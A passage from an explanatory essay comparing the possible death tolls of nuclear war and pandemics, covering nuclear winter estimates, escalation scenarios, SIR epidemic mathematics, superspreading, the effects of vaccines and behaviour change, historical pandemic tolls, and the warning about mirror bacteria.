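The National Academies' 2025 report did not settle the question. The committee ran no models of its own and did not estimate the outcome of any scenario, and its remit excluded fallout. It found that uncertainty builds up from each step to the next, and is relatively large for the fires and their smoke and for human behaviour, including how food markets and governments would respond. Historical urban fires may be a poor guide because building materials and safety standards have changed, and little is known about how rubble burns or how much of the rising soot would be washed out by rain.

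The committee also noted that smoke's effect on sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough, so doubling the soot might not double the damage. It mainly recommended that research groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists do for global warming. According to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the message at the launch was to study the range of possible outcomes and spend less effort on extreme cases.

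This advice is relevant to the figure of five billion deaths. Most modellers of a full-scale war have used 150 million tonnes of soot as their standard case. A war with 2,000 warheads, many aimed at missile silos and bases outside cities, might well produce far less soot.

A United Nations panel is reviewing the evidence and is due to report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The General Assembly set up the panel in December 2024, with 21 experts in subjects from atmospheric science to public health. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes the panel's consultation with governments and campaign groups in New York in April 2026. At another event that week, Robock restated his view that starvation after a nuclear war could kill most of humanity, according to Pugwash's *NPT side event "Effects of a Nuclear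 War"* (2026).

The critics have the harder case to make about a casualty ceiling, because they would need to show that no plausible war could put a large amount of soot into the stratosphere. Showing that one kind of city would produce little soot is not enough, and the studies so far do not rule out a large amount from every plausible war. The 2018 Los Alamos paper considers 100 small weapons, so it does not establish what thousands of larger ones would do. A ceiling in the billions for a whole war therefore seems plausible but unproven, and it is much less certain than the estimate of tens of millions of immediate deaths.

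### From one detonation to many

A war of this size could begin with one nuclear explosion. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's description of Plan A, Russia fires a single nuclear warning shot from near Kaliningrad during a dispute with NATO. NATO answers with one tactical air strike, Russia sends 300 warheads, and within hours the war spreads across most of the northern hemisphere. Alexander Glaser, one of the researchers, concluded that the initial strike is the most dangerous, whoever fires it.

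Escalation can also come from a mistake. El Cronista's *Hay 72 minutos entre la explosión de 100 megatones y el comienzo* summarises a scenario by the journalist Annie Jacobsen in which North Korea attacks the United States. The United States responds with 82 warheads, which cross Russia on their way to North Korea. The Russian government mistakes them for an attack on Russia and launches its own missiles, and the full exchange is over 72 minutes after the first launch. Forces on high alert make such an error more dangerous because leaders have only minutes to discover it.

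Nuclear escalation somewhat resembles an epidemic with an R0 above one, because each strike leads to more than one further strike. The size of the first strike may therefore be a poor predictor of the final toll. A war that starts with a single small warhead could end as badly as one that starts with a hundred. Unlike a virus, which spreads without anyone deciding that it should, a nuclear exchange continues only if someone orders each launch, and that person could refuse. The exchange also stops when the warheads run out.

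The likelihood of escalation is very uncertain. The bombings of 1945 are no guide, because Japan had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and nobody has ever used one against a country that did. Jacobsen's book is a journalist's reconstruction based on interviews and documents, and Glaser said that Plan A was neither a forecast nor the most likely course of a war. Both scenarios show how one detonation could lead to thousands, but not how likely that is. However, SIPRI thinks the risks of miscalculation and escalation are rising, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* (2026).

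### What remains of the contrast

A nuclear war could kill tens or hundreds of millions of people within days, and perhaps billions through famine, so the claim that nuclear harm is bounded and biological harm is not holds for a single device but not for a whole war. Such a famine would kill far more people than the 1918 influenza pandemic did. If the famine estimates are even roughly right, a pathogen would have to be both very contagious and very lethal to kill as many.

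Dismantling warheads still lowers the ceiling of a nuclear war, whereas cutting a stockpile of a transmissible agent does not lower the ceiling of an epidemic. But disarmament may help less than the cut in warheads suggests. Joy would have kept 100 weapons, the same number as in the regional scenario that Los Alamos and the university scientists disagree about. If the university scientists are right, a war fought with those weapons would still cool the planet and damage harvests in countries that took no part in it. It would be a much smaller disaster than the worst case, and most people would probably survive it.

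The contrast also depends on the attacker. Only a very few states can fire hundreds of warheads. A small group that obtained a bomb would be limited to the ceiling for one device, unless a nuclear-armed government blamed another for the explosion and retaliated. If the group instead released a transmissible agent, deaths could spread beyond the place it attacked without anyone retaliating.

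## How spread separates the death toll from the amount released

Once a disease takes hold, the death toll of the epidemic hardly depends on the quantity released. A hypothetical pathogen that nobody has been exposed to before, spreading through a population that does nothing to stop it, shows why.

### Growth from one generation to the next

R0 is the average number of people each case infects when everyone is susceptible. It depends on how quickly infected people pass the disease on and how long they stay infectious. If an infected person infects someone every two days on average and is infectious for four days, R0 is 2. R0 depends on the population as well as the pathogen, since people in a crowded city have more contacts than people in scattered villages.

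With an R0 of 2, one case leads to two, then four, then eight. After n generations there are R0ⁿ new cases, which is about a thousand after ten generations, a million after twenty and a billion after thirty. The time this takes depends on the interval between one case and the cases it causes. *Delaying the International Spread of Pandemic Influenza* (Cooper, Pitman and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a three-day interval, at which new cases rise 128-fold in three weeks. Thirty generations would then take 90 days. A disease with a six-day interval would take twice as long but would infect about as many people in the end.

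Doubling also means that each generation is about as large as all the earlier ones combined. As in a nuclear chain reaction, nearly all the growth comes late, so an epidemic can look minor until shortly before it is enormous. Growth slows as fewer people are left to infect. Unchecked doubling from one case would produce more than eight billion new cases in the 33rd generation alone, exceeding the world's population.

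### Why the epidemic shrinks before everyone has caught it

If people who recover are immune, then as the epidemic grows, more of an infected person's contacts are with people who have already had the disease. The average number of people each case infects falls below R0, to R0 multiplied by the share of the population still susceptible. When R0 is 2 and half the population is immune, each case infects one other person on average, and the epidemic stops growing. The immune share at which growth stops is called the herd immunity threshold and equals 1 − 1/R0.

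The classic treatment of the problem, *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (Kermack and McKendrick, 1927), showed that an epidemic can die out while many people are still susceptible and the germ is as dangerous as ever. People at the time commonly explained the end of an epidemic by saying that either everyone susceptible had caught the disease or the germ had become weaker.

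The simplest version of their theory, now known as the SIR model, sorts the population into susceptible (S), infected (I) and removed (R), each measured as a share of the whole. Three equations describe how the shares change over time:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the rate at which an infected person infects others when everyone is susceptible, γ is the rate at which infected people recover or die, and R0 is β divided by γ. New infections depend on S multiplied by I because each requires contact between a susceptible person and an infected one. The number of people infected at once peaks when βS equals γ, or when the susceptible share S has fallen to 1/R0. "Removed" covers both the recovered and the dead, since neither can catch the disease again or pass it on.

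The epidemic continues past the herd immunity threshold because a great many people are infectious at that point. *Epidemic interventions* (Gog and Hollingsworth, 2021) derives the share of the population infected at the peak as 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0. For an R0 of 2 this is 15%, or 1.2 billion people if the whole world peaked together. Each of them infects slightly less than one other person on average, and those people infect others in turn, so a large number of cases occur during the decline.

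Epidemiologists call the infections after the peak the overshoot. Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model* that the overshoot in that model can never exceed 29.84% of the population. It reaches that maximum when R0 is about 2.15, in which case about five in six people catch the disease by the end of the epidemic. A more contagious disease infects more people overall but has a smaller overshoot, because it has already infected most of the population by its peak.

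Kermack and McKendrick found a rule for diseases that are barely contagious enough to spread. The epidemic leaves the number of susceptible people about as far below the threshold as it was above it at the start. With an R0 of 1.1, for example, the threshold is reached when 9% of the population is immune, and about 18% eventually catches the disease. A pathogen with an R0 of 0.95 would cause no epidemic in the same population, because its R0 is below one. In a world of eight billion people, raising R0 from 0.95 to 1.1 would therefore lead to about 1.4 billion more infections.

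### The final-size equation

The final size of an epidemic is the share of the population that has caught the disease by the time it ends. It can be worked out without tracking the epidemic day by day. Suppose that a share z of N people catch the disease. Each of them has, on average, R0 contacts close enough to infect someone, scattered at random over the whole population. That makes R0 × z × N such contacts, or R0 × z per person. When random events average m per person, the chance that a given person experiences none is exp(−m). The share of people who escape is therefore exp(−R0z), and everyone else catches the disease:

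z = 1 − exp(−R0z)

The equation comes from Kermack and McKendrick, who used different symbols and, as *A simple model for behaviour change in epidemics* notes, did not state R0 explicitly. *Optimal but unequitable prophylactic distribution of vaccine* sets out the probabilistic derivation, which applies more widely than the SIR model. The derivation uses the total number of contacts and ignores when they happen, so a delay between catching a disease and becoming infectious changes the speed of the epidemic but not its final size, as *Daily profile of COVID-19 infections in Europe* also notes.

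Because z appears on both sides of the equation, the easiest way to solve it is to guess a value and feed the result back in repeatedly. For an R0 of 2, a first guess of 1 gives 0.865, then 0.823, then 0.807, and the values settle at 0.797, so about 80% of people catch the disease.

The table converts the final size into a death toll, assuming a population of eight billion and a 1% infection fatality ratio (the share of infected people who die).

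| R0 | Herd immunity threshold | Infected at the peak | Infected by the end | Overshoot | Deaths if 1% of those infected die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 6% | 58% | 25% | 47 million |
| 2 | 50% | 15% | 80% | 30% | 64 million |
| 3 | 67% | 30% | 94% | 27% | 75 million |

Doubling R0 from 1.5 to 3 raises the toll by only about 60%, because most people catch the disease in either case. With a fatality ratio of 1%, a single epidemic of this kind could kill at most 80 million of eight billion people, however contagious the disease was. The toll is proportional to the fatality ratio, so a ratio of 10% would make every figure in the last column ten times as large.

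Even the lowest toll in the table is higher than the 34 million immediate deaths in Princeton's simulated war between the United States and Russia. But even with an R0 of 3, a disease would have to kill about 70% of the people it infected to match the 5.3 billion left without enough food in the worst nuclear winter scenario. The mathematics of spread explains how a disease could reach billions of people, but not whether such a disease could also kill most of them.

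### How far to trust the equation

The figures in the table rest on the strong assumptions that everyone is susceptible at the start, that one infection gives lasting immunity, and that any two people in the world are equally likely to meet. They also assume that nobody changes their behaviour and that no vaccine or treatment arrives. Gog and Hollingsworth see such results as benchmarks for checking more complicated models, and think the simplest models are rarely suitable for precise projections.

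People mix unevenly, which usually makes epidemics smaller. Those with many contacts tend to catch a disease early. Once they are immune, the disease spreads less easily and starts to decline before 1 − 1/R0 of the population has had it. Gog and Hollingsworth quote a colleague who calls this "the most rediscovered result in epidemiology". Cooper and colleagues likewise expect uneven mixing to somewhat reduce the share of each city that catches influenza.

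Existing immunity can make a much larger difference. In their main scenario for pandemic influenza, Cooper and colleagues assumed a peak R0 of 3 but only 60% of people susceptible at the start, so each early case infects at most 1.8 others. If R0 stayed at its peak throughout, about 44% of the population would be infected according to the final-size equation, compared with 94% if everyone were susceptible. The table is therefore a fair guide only for a pathogen to which nobody has any immunity.

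Data from epidemics that nobody tried to stop are scarce. Nguyen and colleagues compared the SIR model with the first wave of COVID-19 in Manaus, a Brazilian city that took few effective measures. They estimated R0 at about 2.3, for which the model predicts an overshoot (the share of the population infected after the peak) of roughly 29%. Antibody tests suggested that about 36% of the city had caught the virus by the peak and a further 30% by mid-August, which is very close to the predicted overshoot.

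The model's totals fit much less well. With an R0 of 2.3, it implies that 57% of people would have caught the virus by the peak and 86% by the end, about 20 percentage points more than the tests indicated at each stage. The predicted overshoot matched well because both predictions were too high by about the same amount. The measures that Manaus did take and uneven mixing may explain the gap, and Nguyen and colleagues call their analysis rudimentary. Still, the city's experience suggests that the equation's result is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, at least for a single wave.

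This is less of a problem for a casualty ceiling than for a prediction, but a case in which nobody avoids other people or develops a vaccine is probably worse than any plausible outbreak.

### A hundred times more initial infections

The final-size equation above leaves out the number of people infected at the start. Kermack and McKendrick included it in their published version, but it makes almost no difference unless it is a sizeable share of the population.

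Suppose one epidemic begins with a single case and another, of the same disease, begins with 100. If the disease has an R0 of 2, the smaller epidemic doubles with each generation and reaches 100 current cases after log₂(100), or about 6.6, generations. About 100 people have already recovered by then, but among eight billion people the epidemic will still follow practically the same course as the one that began with 100 cases. With three days between generations, the hundredfold difference at the start delays the smaller epidemic by about 20 days.

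In Kermack and McKendrick's full equation, each additional initial infection adds about 0.34 infections to the final count, so starting with 100 cases instead of one adds about 34 infections to a total of 6.4 billion. If 1% of infected people die, the expected death toll rises by about a third of one death.

Each extra initial infection adds less than one to the total because four in five of the people infected at the start would have caught the disease later anyway. The remaining fifth are additional cases, and late in the epidemic each of them leads to about 0.7 further infections, counting the whole chain that follows. Even a million initial infections would add only about 340,000 to the total, an increase of 0.005%.

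By contrast, a hundred identical bombs on a hundred similar cities would kill about a hundred times as many people as one, and a hundred times as much poison could harm up to a hundred times as many. Under the cube-root rule, a single nuclear bomb with a hundred times the energy would cause blast damage over about 22 times the area. For the epidemic, releasing a hundred times as much would change the death toll too little to be detectable in any real count.

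For the same reason, preventing 99 out of 100 initial infections only delays the epidemic if the last one still starts sustained spread. Travel restrictions have the same limitation. Cooper and colleagues give an example of 128-fold growth in three weeks, where cutting travel out of an infected city to 1/128 of its normal level would delay the export of cases by only about three weeks. In their simulation of an influenza pandemic spreading among 105 cities, even stopping 99.9% of air travel delayed the epidemic by no more than four months in most cities.

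In *Effectiveness of travel restrictions in the rapid containment of human influenza*, Mateus, Otete and colleagues (2014) reviewed 23 studies. In one model, stopping 90%, 99% and 99.9% of infected travellers at the border delayed an epidemic by about 11.5, 23 and 35 days respectively. Each tenfold reduction in infected arrivals added roughly the same delay, as expected if the epidemic grows exponentially. Across the studies, travel restrictions reduced the number of new cases by less than 3%. In a simulation of the United States, cutting long-distance travel by 90% changed the total number of cases by at most 0.5 per 100 inhabitants.

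Most of these results come from simulations that assume exponential growth, so their agreement with the reasoning is only weak evidence for it. The few observations are harder to interpret. *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings*, another review, cites a study in which international flights fell by 27% and influenza deaths peaked two weeks later than usual. With an R0 of 2 and a three-day interval, a cut of that size should have delayed the peak by less than two days. Seasonal influenza spreads more slowly, which would lengthen the delay somewhat, and the timing of one season could have shifted for many other reasons. The simulations in the same review also vary, with travel reductions of 90% to 99% delaying the peak by between one and twelve weeks.

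The comparison between one initial case and 100 assumes that nobody responds to the outbreak. In a real epidemic, a 20-day delay might be long enough for people to start avoiding contact or for a government to detect the outbreak. Starting with 100 cases would remove that time, so the quantity released could affect the death toll indirectly, though still far less than in proportion.

### Introductions that die out

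The equations treat the number of infected people as a smooth quantity, which is reasonable for thousands of cases but not for one. An R0 of 2 is an average, so one infected person might infect five others while another infects nobody. If the first few people happen to infect no one, the epidemic never begins.

For a disease that spreads purely at random, with everybody equally infectious, let q be the chance that the chain of infections from one case dies out. This happens only if every chain started by the people that case infects also dies out, so q = exp(−R0(1 − q)). As *Beyond R0* explains, this is the final-size equation again, with q in place of 1 − z. When R0 is 2, a single introduction therefore has a 20% chance of dying out, the same as a person's chance of escaping a full epidemic. The chance is 42% when R0 is 1.5 and 6% when R0 is 3.

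These figures are too low for many real diseases, because people vary widely in how infectious they are. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, a small number of patients infected unusually many others, which epidemiologists call superspreading events. In *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, Lloyd-Smith and colleagues (2005) found that such variation makes a new disease more likely to go extinct and outbreaks rarer, but makes the outbreaks that do occur more explosive.

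They described the variation with a number k, the dispersion parameter. The lower k is, the more unevenly people transmit the disease. The chance that one introduction dies out then becomes:

q = (1 + R0(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

For SARS, the dispersion parameter k was about 0.16, according to *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants*. With that value and an R0 of 3, a single introduction has a 24% chance of starting an epidemic, compared with 94% at the same R0 if everyone were equally infectious. Most infected people pass the disease to nobody, so a chain of transmission usually ends before it reaches one of the few who would infect many.

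COVID-19 appears to have spread at least as unevenly. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* puts k at around 0.1, which suggests that about 10% of infected people may have caused 80% of the spread. If the hypothetical pathogen with an R0 of 2 had the same k, 74% of cases would infect nobody, and a single introduction would die out 89% of the time. *Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility through household studies* cites a review in which 21 of 26 studies found marked superspreading of COVID-19, but their estimates of the share of people responsible for 80% of infections ranged from 1% to 38%.

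Genetic data from Canada show the same pattern in an actual epidemic. *A small number of early introductions seeded widespread transmission of SARS-CoV-2* traces between 579 and 682 introductions of the virus into Québec during the first wave. More than half appeared in only one sequenced sample, while between 7 and 12, roughly 1%, each led to more than 50 sequenced cases. Only about 5% of cases were sequenced, so an introduction seen once might have caused 20 cases. The successful introductions came early, and later ones may have failed because people had become more careful, in which case the proportion that failed overstates the role of chance.

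The number of initial infections matters more at this stage than at any other. If each introduction dies out with probability q, independently of the others, then n of them all die out with probability qⁿ, which falls quickly as n rises. *SARS-CoV-2 infection in UK university students* fits this formula to outbreaks at British universities in autumn 2020. The estimated chance that one infected arrival led to no outbreak was about 96%, but universities that expected more infected arrivals were more likely to have an outbreak. At 96%, about 16 infected arrivals would give even odds of an outbreak. The estimate counts only outbreaks above 200 cases on campuses with control measures, so it doesn't directly apply to a pathogen spreading without them.

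However, the effect of extra introductions soon levels off. In the simulations in *Multi-scale modelling reveals that early super-spreader events are a likely contributor*, new variants of the COVID-19 virus often died out when they began with one infection. With ten, they still died out fairly often if transmission was low and very uneven. With 100, they rarely died out under any of the assumptions tested. Starting with more than 100 infections doesn't make an epidemic much more likely or noticeably larger.

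Chance extinction therefore lowers the probability of a catastrophe without lowering the casualty ceiling. The hypothetical disease with an R0 of 2 and a fatality ratio of 1% would either die out after a small number of cases or, if nobody responded, kill about 64 million people. Very few outcomes would fall in between, so the fact that most introductions die out harmlessly is poor evidence of what the next one could do.

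## What limits a pandemic in practice

The hypothetical disease would kill 64 million people if everybody carried on as normal and medicine didn't help. In a real pandemic, people stay at home, governments close borders and scientists look for a vaccine. Some of these responses prevent deaths, while others only postpone them unless another measure follows.

### Behaviour change

If everyone halved their contacts, a disease with an R0 of 2 would stop growing, because each case would infect one other person on average. But most people would still be susceptible, and the epidemic would resume once contacts returned to normal. Without a vaccine, temporary caution can at best end the epidemic at the herd immunity threshold and prevent the overshoot beyond it. For an R0 of 2, 50% of people would then be infected rather than 80%, and 40 million would die rather than 64 million.

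In the United States, COVID-19 vaccines arrived while many people were still taking precautions. Atkeson and Kissler (2024), in *The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on US Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19*, estimate that this combination saved close to 800,000 American lives. According to Brookings' summary of the paper, about 1.18 million Americans died over four years, about 40% fewer than the 1.98 million deaths modeled without that combination.

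Neither vaccines nor behaviour change would have achieved this alone. Colorado Public Radio (2024) quotes the paper's conclusion that, without vaccines, nearly everyone would eventually have caught the virus and faced the high risk that comes with a first infection. If people had not changed their behaviour, most would have caught it before they could get a vaccine. According to CU Boulder's *Social distancing plus vaccines prevented 800,000 COVID deaths* (2025), 68% of Americans were vaccinated before their first infection, and without the vaccine their risk of dying could have been up to four times as high.

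The public response was stronger and lasted longer than Atkeson and Kissler had expected from past influenza pandemics and the models based on them. A deadlier disease might well frighten people into greater caution. But surveys in *Epidemic-induced local awareness behavior inferred from surveys and genetic sequence data* (2024) found that people took fewer voluntary precautions against local outbreaks as the pandemic went on, although their compliance with official rules followed a different pattern.

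How much caution limits an epidemic also depends on what people respond to. In the simulations in *Modeling adaptive forward-looking behavior in epidemics on networks* (2023), people who reacted only to the overall number of cases lowered and delayed the peak but did little to reduce total infections. People who reacted strongly to infections among their own contacts almost suppressed the epidemic. In a model in *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness* (2026), awareness persists and always lowers the long-run share of people infected, but it does not eliminate the disease.

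Evidence from 1918 supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. *The COVID-19 Pandemic*, a public health review, cites an analysis of 17 American cities, which found lower peaks and fewer deaths in those that isolated patients and banned meetings. St. Louis banned mass gatherings and had a lower death rate than Philadelphia, which allowed large marches. However, according to *Deaths from Bacterial Pneumonia during 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*, these cities probably did not slow the influenza virus much, because it spread so fast. Keeping people apart may instead have protected influenza patients from the bacteria that often killed them.

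### Vaccines and treatment

A vaccine can prevent more deaths than any other measure if it arrives in time. With an R0 of 2 and three days between successive cases, an uncontrolled epidemic can spread through the world's population in about three months. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about a year, faster than any earlier vaccine for a new disease. Other measures therefore have to slow a fast-spreading disease until a vaccine is ready. People also have to be willing to take the vaccine. Atkeson and Kissler estimate that 273,000 deaths were avoidable in the second half of 2021, when many Americans were not getting vaccinated.

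Treatment lowers the infection fatality ratio, and the death toll falls in proportion. Doctors in 1918 had no antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that often followed influenza, so the same virus would probably kill a smaller share of the people it infected today. Drugs have also kept many people with HIV alive since the 1990s, although there is still no vaccine.

But hospitals can treat a smaller share of patients when many people are ill at once. If 15% of the world's population were infected at the same time, as the simple model predicts for an R0 of 2, many patients would get no hospital care. Caution that flattens the peak can therefore save lives even if the same number of people eventually catch the disease.

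### Isolation and uneven contact

Travel restrictions that stop most journeys delay an epidemic by weeks or months, but a place that keeps out every infected person avoids it. Few places can do this for long, and isolation leaves people without immunity when the disease arrives. Iceland had about 50,000 people in 1703, and a smallpox epidemic that began in 1707 killed about 18,000. Measles killed about 40,000 people in Fiji in 1875. Isolation can therefore protect a few remote communities well, but it does little to limit a pandemic worldwide unless it lasts until there is a vaccine.

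*A novel geo-hierarchical population mobility model for spatial spreading of resurgent epidemics* observes that large epidemics in recent decades have come in repeated waves and assumes that each infected less than a tenth of the population. That fraction is a poor guide to a ceiling, because the paper's examples include seasonal influenza and measles, to which many people were already immune. The 1918 influenza affected roughly 500 million people, more than a quarter of the world's population.

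A change to the final-size equation shows roughly how much smaller uneven contact makes an epidemic. If people's chances of catching the disease follow an exponential distribution, with many well below the average and a few far above it, the share who escape infection is 1/(1 + R0z) rather than exp(−R0z), where z is the share infected. The final size z is then 1 − 1/R0. Even this much variation reduces the toll by less than half, from 80% of people infected to 50% for an R0 of 2, and from 94% to 67% for an R0 of 3.

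### Whether killing the host slows the spread

A pathogen that kills its host quickly has less time to infect anyone else, so natural selection should favor milder strains. But strains that multiply more in the body may be more infectious as well as more harmful, which would give them an advantage. Many biologists therefore expect selection to lead to an intermediate level of harm, an idea they call the virulence trade-off.

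A disease that kills people while they are still infectious spreads less, even if it doesn't evolve. In the earlier example, the disease had an R0 of 2 and an infectious period of four days. If nine in ten victims died after two days, the R0 would fall to 1.1, and the disease would infect about 18% of people rather than 80%. It would still kill 16% of the population. If the deaths came after the infectious period, they would not slow the spread. People with untreated HIV can infect others for years before they die, so the virus's high lethality has done little to stop it. Illness can also reduce spread before death. *A simple model for behaviour change in epidemics* notes that people who feel very ill tend to make fewer contacts.

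Evolution limits a pandemic more slowly. In 1950 Australia released the myxoma virus to control wild rabbits, and the first strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Less lethal strains became common within a few years, as the trade-off predicts, but by then the virus had killed most of the country's rabbits. Diseases also don't always become milder. The 1918 influenza began with a wave in the spring, but its deadliest wave was the second, which began in late August. *The influenza of 1918* suggests that a mutation probably helped the virus spread more widely in the second wave.

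Whether the trade-off would restrain a deliberately made pathogen is disputed. A pathogen needs only about thirty doublings to reach billions of people, which may be too few for milder strains to take over. The trade-off may also apply less to an organism that did not evolve naturally, because selection favours pathogens that persist, and someone who wanted to cause harm would not need the disease to last.

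A pathogen that evolution has not adapted to people may spread poorly, and any mutation that helped it spread might also make it less deadly. No disease on record both spreads as easily as measles and kills most of the people it infects, which suggests that these traits are hard to combine. But natural selection does little to favor the combination, so its absence in nature is only weak evidence that nobody could create it. The trade-off makes a pandemic that kills most people less likely, but it is too uncertain, and may take effect too slowly, to set a casualty ceiling.

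### Death tolls of past pandemics

The death tolls of past pandemics show what has happened with these limits in place, though most of the medical limits are recent. The ranges for the first three pandemics below come from *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020), which took them mainly from published lists, including Wikipedia's.

| Pandemic | Estimated deaths | World population | Share killed |
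|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1331–1353 | 75 to 200 million | 392 million | 19% to 51% |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 17 to 100 million | 1.8 billion | 1% to 6% |
| HIV/AIDS, to 2020 | 25 to 35 million | 3.7 billion (about 1970) | 0.7% to 0.9% |
| COVID-19 | 7 million reported, over 25 million in some estimates | 7.8 billion | 0.1% to 0.3% |

Only the Black Death exceeds Grey and Segerie's 10% threshold for a catastrophe by deaths alone. The middle of the estimated range is about 35% of the world's population, equivalent to 2.7 billion people today. That is about half the number who would go without enough food in the worst nuclear winter scenario. But plague spread largely through fleas, living conditions were very different, and antibiotics now treat it. The estimate also depends on how many people died in places that left few records.

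Estimates of deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic vary almost sixfold, from 17 million to 100 million. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, give a range of 20 to 100 million and use 32 million. *How to Best Protect People With Diabetes From the Impact of SARS-CoV-2* gives 50 million deaths among some 500 million people affected, which would mean that the disease killed one in ten of them. If 17 million of the 500 million died, it killed about one in thirty.

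The HIV/AIDS toll has built up over decades and has continued to rise since 2020, so it is less comparable with the toll of a single wave. COVID-19 is better documented, but governments missed many deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone, several times the number of COVID-19 deaths that countries had reported by then.

### How common extreme epidemics are

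A few pandemics account for most of the deaths in the historical record. Cirillo and Taleb compiled data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death caused almost 40% of the deaths. They conclude that the tolls have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of the average.

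Exponential growth can produce such a tail. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, observes that epidemics' growth rates vary much less than their death tolls. Suppose deaths grow as L × e^(gT), where L is the starting number, g the growth rate and T the time. If the chance that g exceeds some value y falls as e^(−λy), where λ sets how fast it falls, then the chance that the toll exceeds x is (x/L)^(−λ/T). This is a power law, so multiplying the toll by ten divides the probability by the same factor, however large the toll already is.

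Cirillo and Taleb's fit implies a factor of only about four. Taken literally, a tail that heavy has an infinite average, which is impossible in a finite population. They deal with this by stretching the scale before they fit the curve:

z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L))

Here y is the actual toll, L is now the smallest toll considered, and H is the world population, which Cirillo and Taleb put at 7.7 billion. Small tolls barely change, and even the Black Death's 137.5 million becomes about 139 million. Seven billion becomes about 18 billion, and a toll equal to the whole population becomes infinite. Cirillo and Taleb fit a power law to the stretched tolls above 200,000, then convert the result back to the real scale. This gives an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics in that range, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. The historical average is lower because the record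 is too short to include the rarest and worst events.

The method keeps the average death toll finite but provides little evidence about how close a pandemic's toll could come to eight billion. No pandemic on record killed more than about 200 million people, so the part of the curve above that number comes entirely from the formula.

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, fitted the same data equally well with a log-normal distribution, whose probabilities eventually fall faster than a power law's. He could not tell random samples drawn from it from the real tolls. The choice of distribution greatly affects predictions. For an epidemic that has already killed a million people, the expected final toll is 21 million based on the historical average, 109 million under the log-normal curve, and infinite under an uncapped power law.

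Corral also criticises the data. The list of 72 epidemics includes only the Black Death between 735 and 1485, but 11 that began after 2007. He easily found ten missing epidemics in Spain alone that each killed more than 10,000 people. Cirillo and Taleb had tested their result by changing the tolls by up to 20% and leaving out up to seven events at random. As Corral points out, leaving out more events can't correct for the ones that historians never recorded. He still thinks a power law is plausible in theory, partly because a society that fights an epidemic may hold each case to about one new infection, and the death toll then varies enormously by chance.

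Marani and colleagues used a larger record of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, 182 of which have known death tolls. They measured each epidemic's intensity (deaths per year as a share of the world's population) and also found a power law. In their fit, an epidemic ten times as intense is about one-fifth as likely. They estimate that a pandemic as intense as the 1918 influenza now occurs about once in 400 years, with a 95% range of 332 to 489 years. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which they consider possible in the coming decades, the interval would fall to 127 years.

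Marani and colleagues left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, so their curve describes diseases that medicine could do little about. In a conference abstract, they estimated that pandemics killing most of humanity occur less than 12,000 years apart on average, even if a vaccine takes only a year. This estimate extends the curve to roughly 90 times the intensity of the 1918 influenza pandemic, far beyond any event in their record. The true interval could be much longer, or no natural disease may be able to kill that many people.

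All of these studies count natural epidemics. The rate at which animal diseases pass to people can't tell us how often someone would release an engineered pathogen, or whether anyone would want to start a pandemic at all. An engineered pathogen might also differ from natural ones in how contagious and lethal it was, and curves fitted to past epidemics can't be used to estimate the difference. Those curves do give a good reason to distrust averages from a short record, including the low average death toll of the few biological attacks so far.

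### The Clade X and Event 201 exercises

Some of the most quoted pandemic tolls come from tabletop exercises, in which officials and experts act out their response to an invented disease. In Clade X, held in May 2018, a fictional group releases an engineered virus. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2018), which ran the exercise, the virus kills 150 million people within a year, including 15 million Americans. Business Insider reports the same toll over 20 months, and adds that the scenario's creator expected up to 900 million deaths if nobody developed a vaccine.

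In Event 201, an exercise the center held with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation in October 2019, a new coronavirus kills 65 million people in 18 months, with no vaccine in the first year. Nautilus' *The Good and Bad News of a Coronavirus Pandemic Model* called that toll "likely far too high" as a forecast for COVID-19. Countries had reported about 3.5 million COVID-19 deaths after 72 weeks.

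The center says that Clade X and Event 201 were both fictional, including the inputs to their models. Scenario writers choose how contagious and lethal the disease is, and those choices largely determine the death toll. The exercises can reveal weaknesses in a government's plans, but they are not evidence of how many people a real pandemic would kill.

### Mirror bacteria

Most limits on a pandemic depend on the pathogen having to pass between people whose bodies can fight it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including the Nobel laureates Gregory Winter and Jack Szostak, warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape several of these limits. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things almost always use the same one of the two. No mirror bacterium exists, but one would use the opposite forms throughout.

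The body's defences recognise molecules partly by their shape, so they might fail to detect or break down a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that attack ordinary bacteria might not attack it either. Chemistry World's *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts* reports that the panel could not rule out lethal infections across many species of plants and animals, including humans.

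If mirror bacteria could live in soil or water, they could keep spreading after killing their hosts, and keeping people apart would not be enough to prevent infection. Damage to crops could add deaths from hunger, as in a nuclear winter. Slides from a National Academies workshop describe medical and other countermeasures as feasible but probably insufficient to prevent widespread harm.

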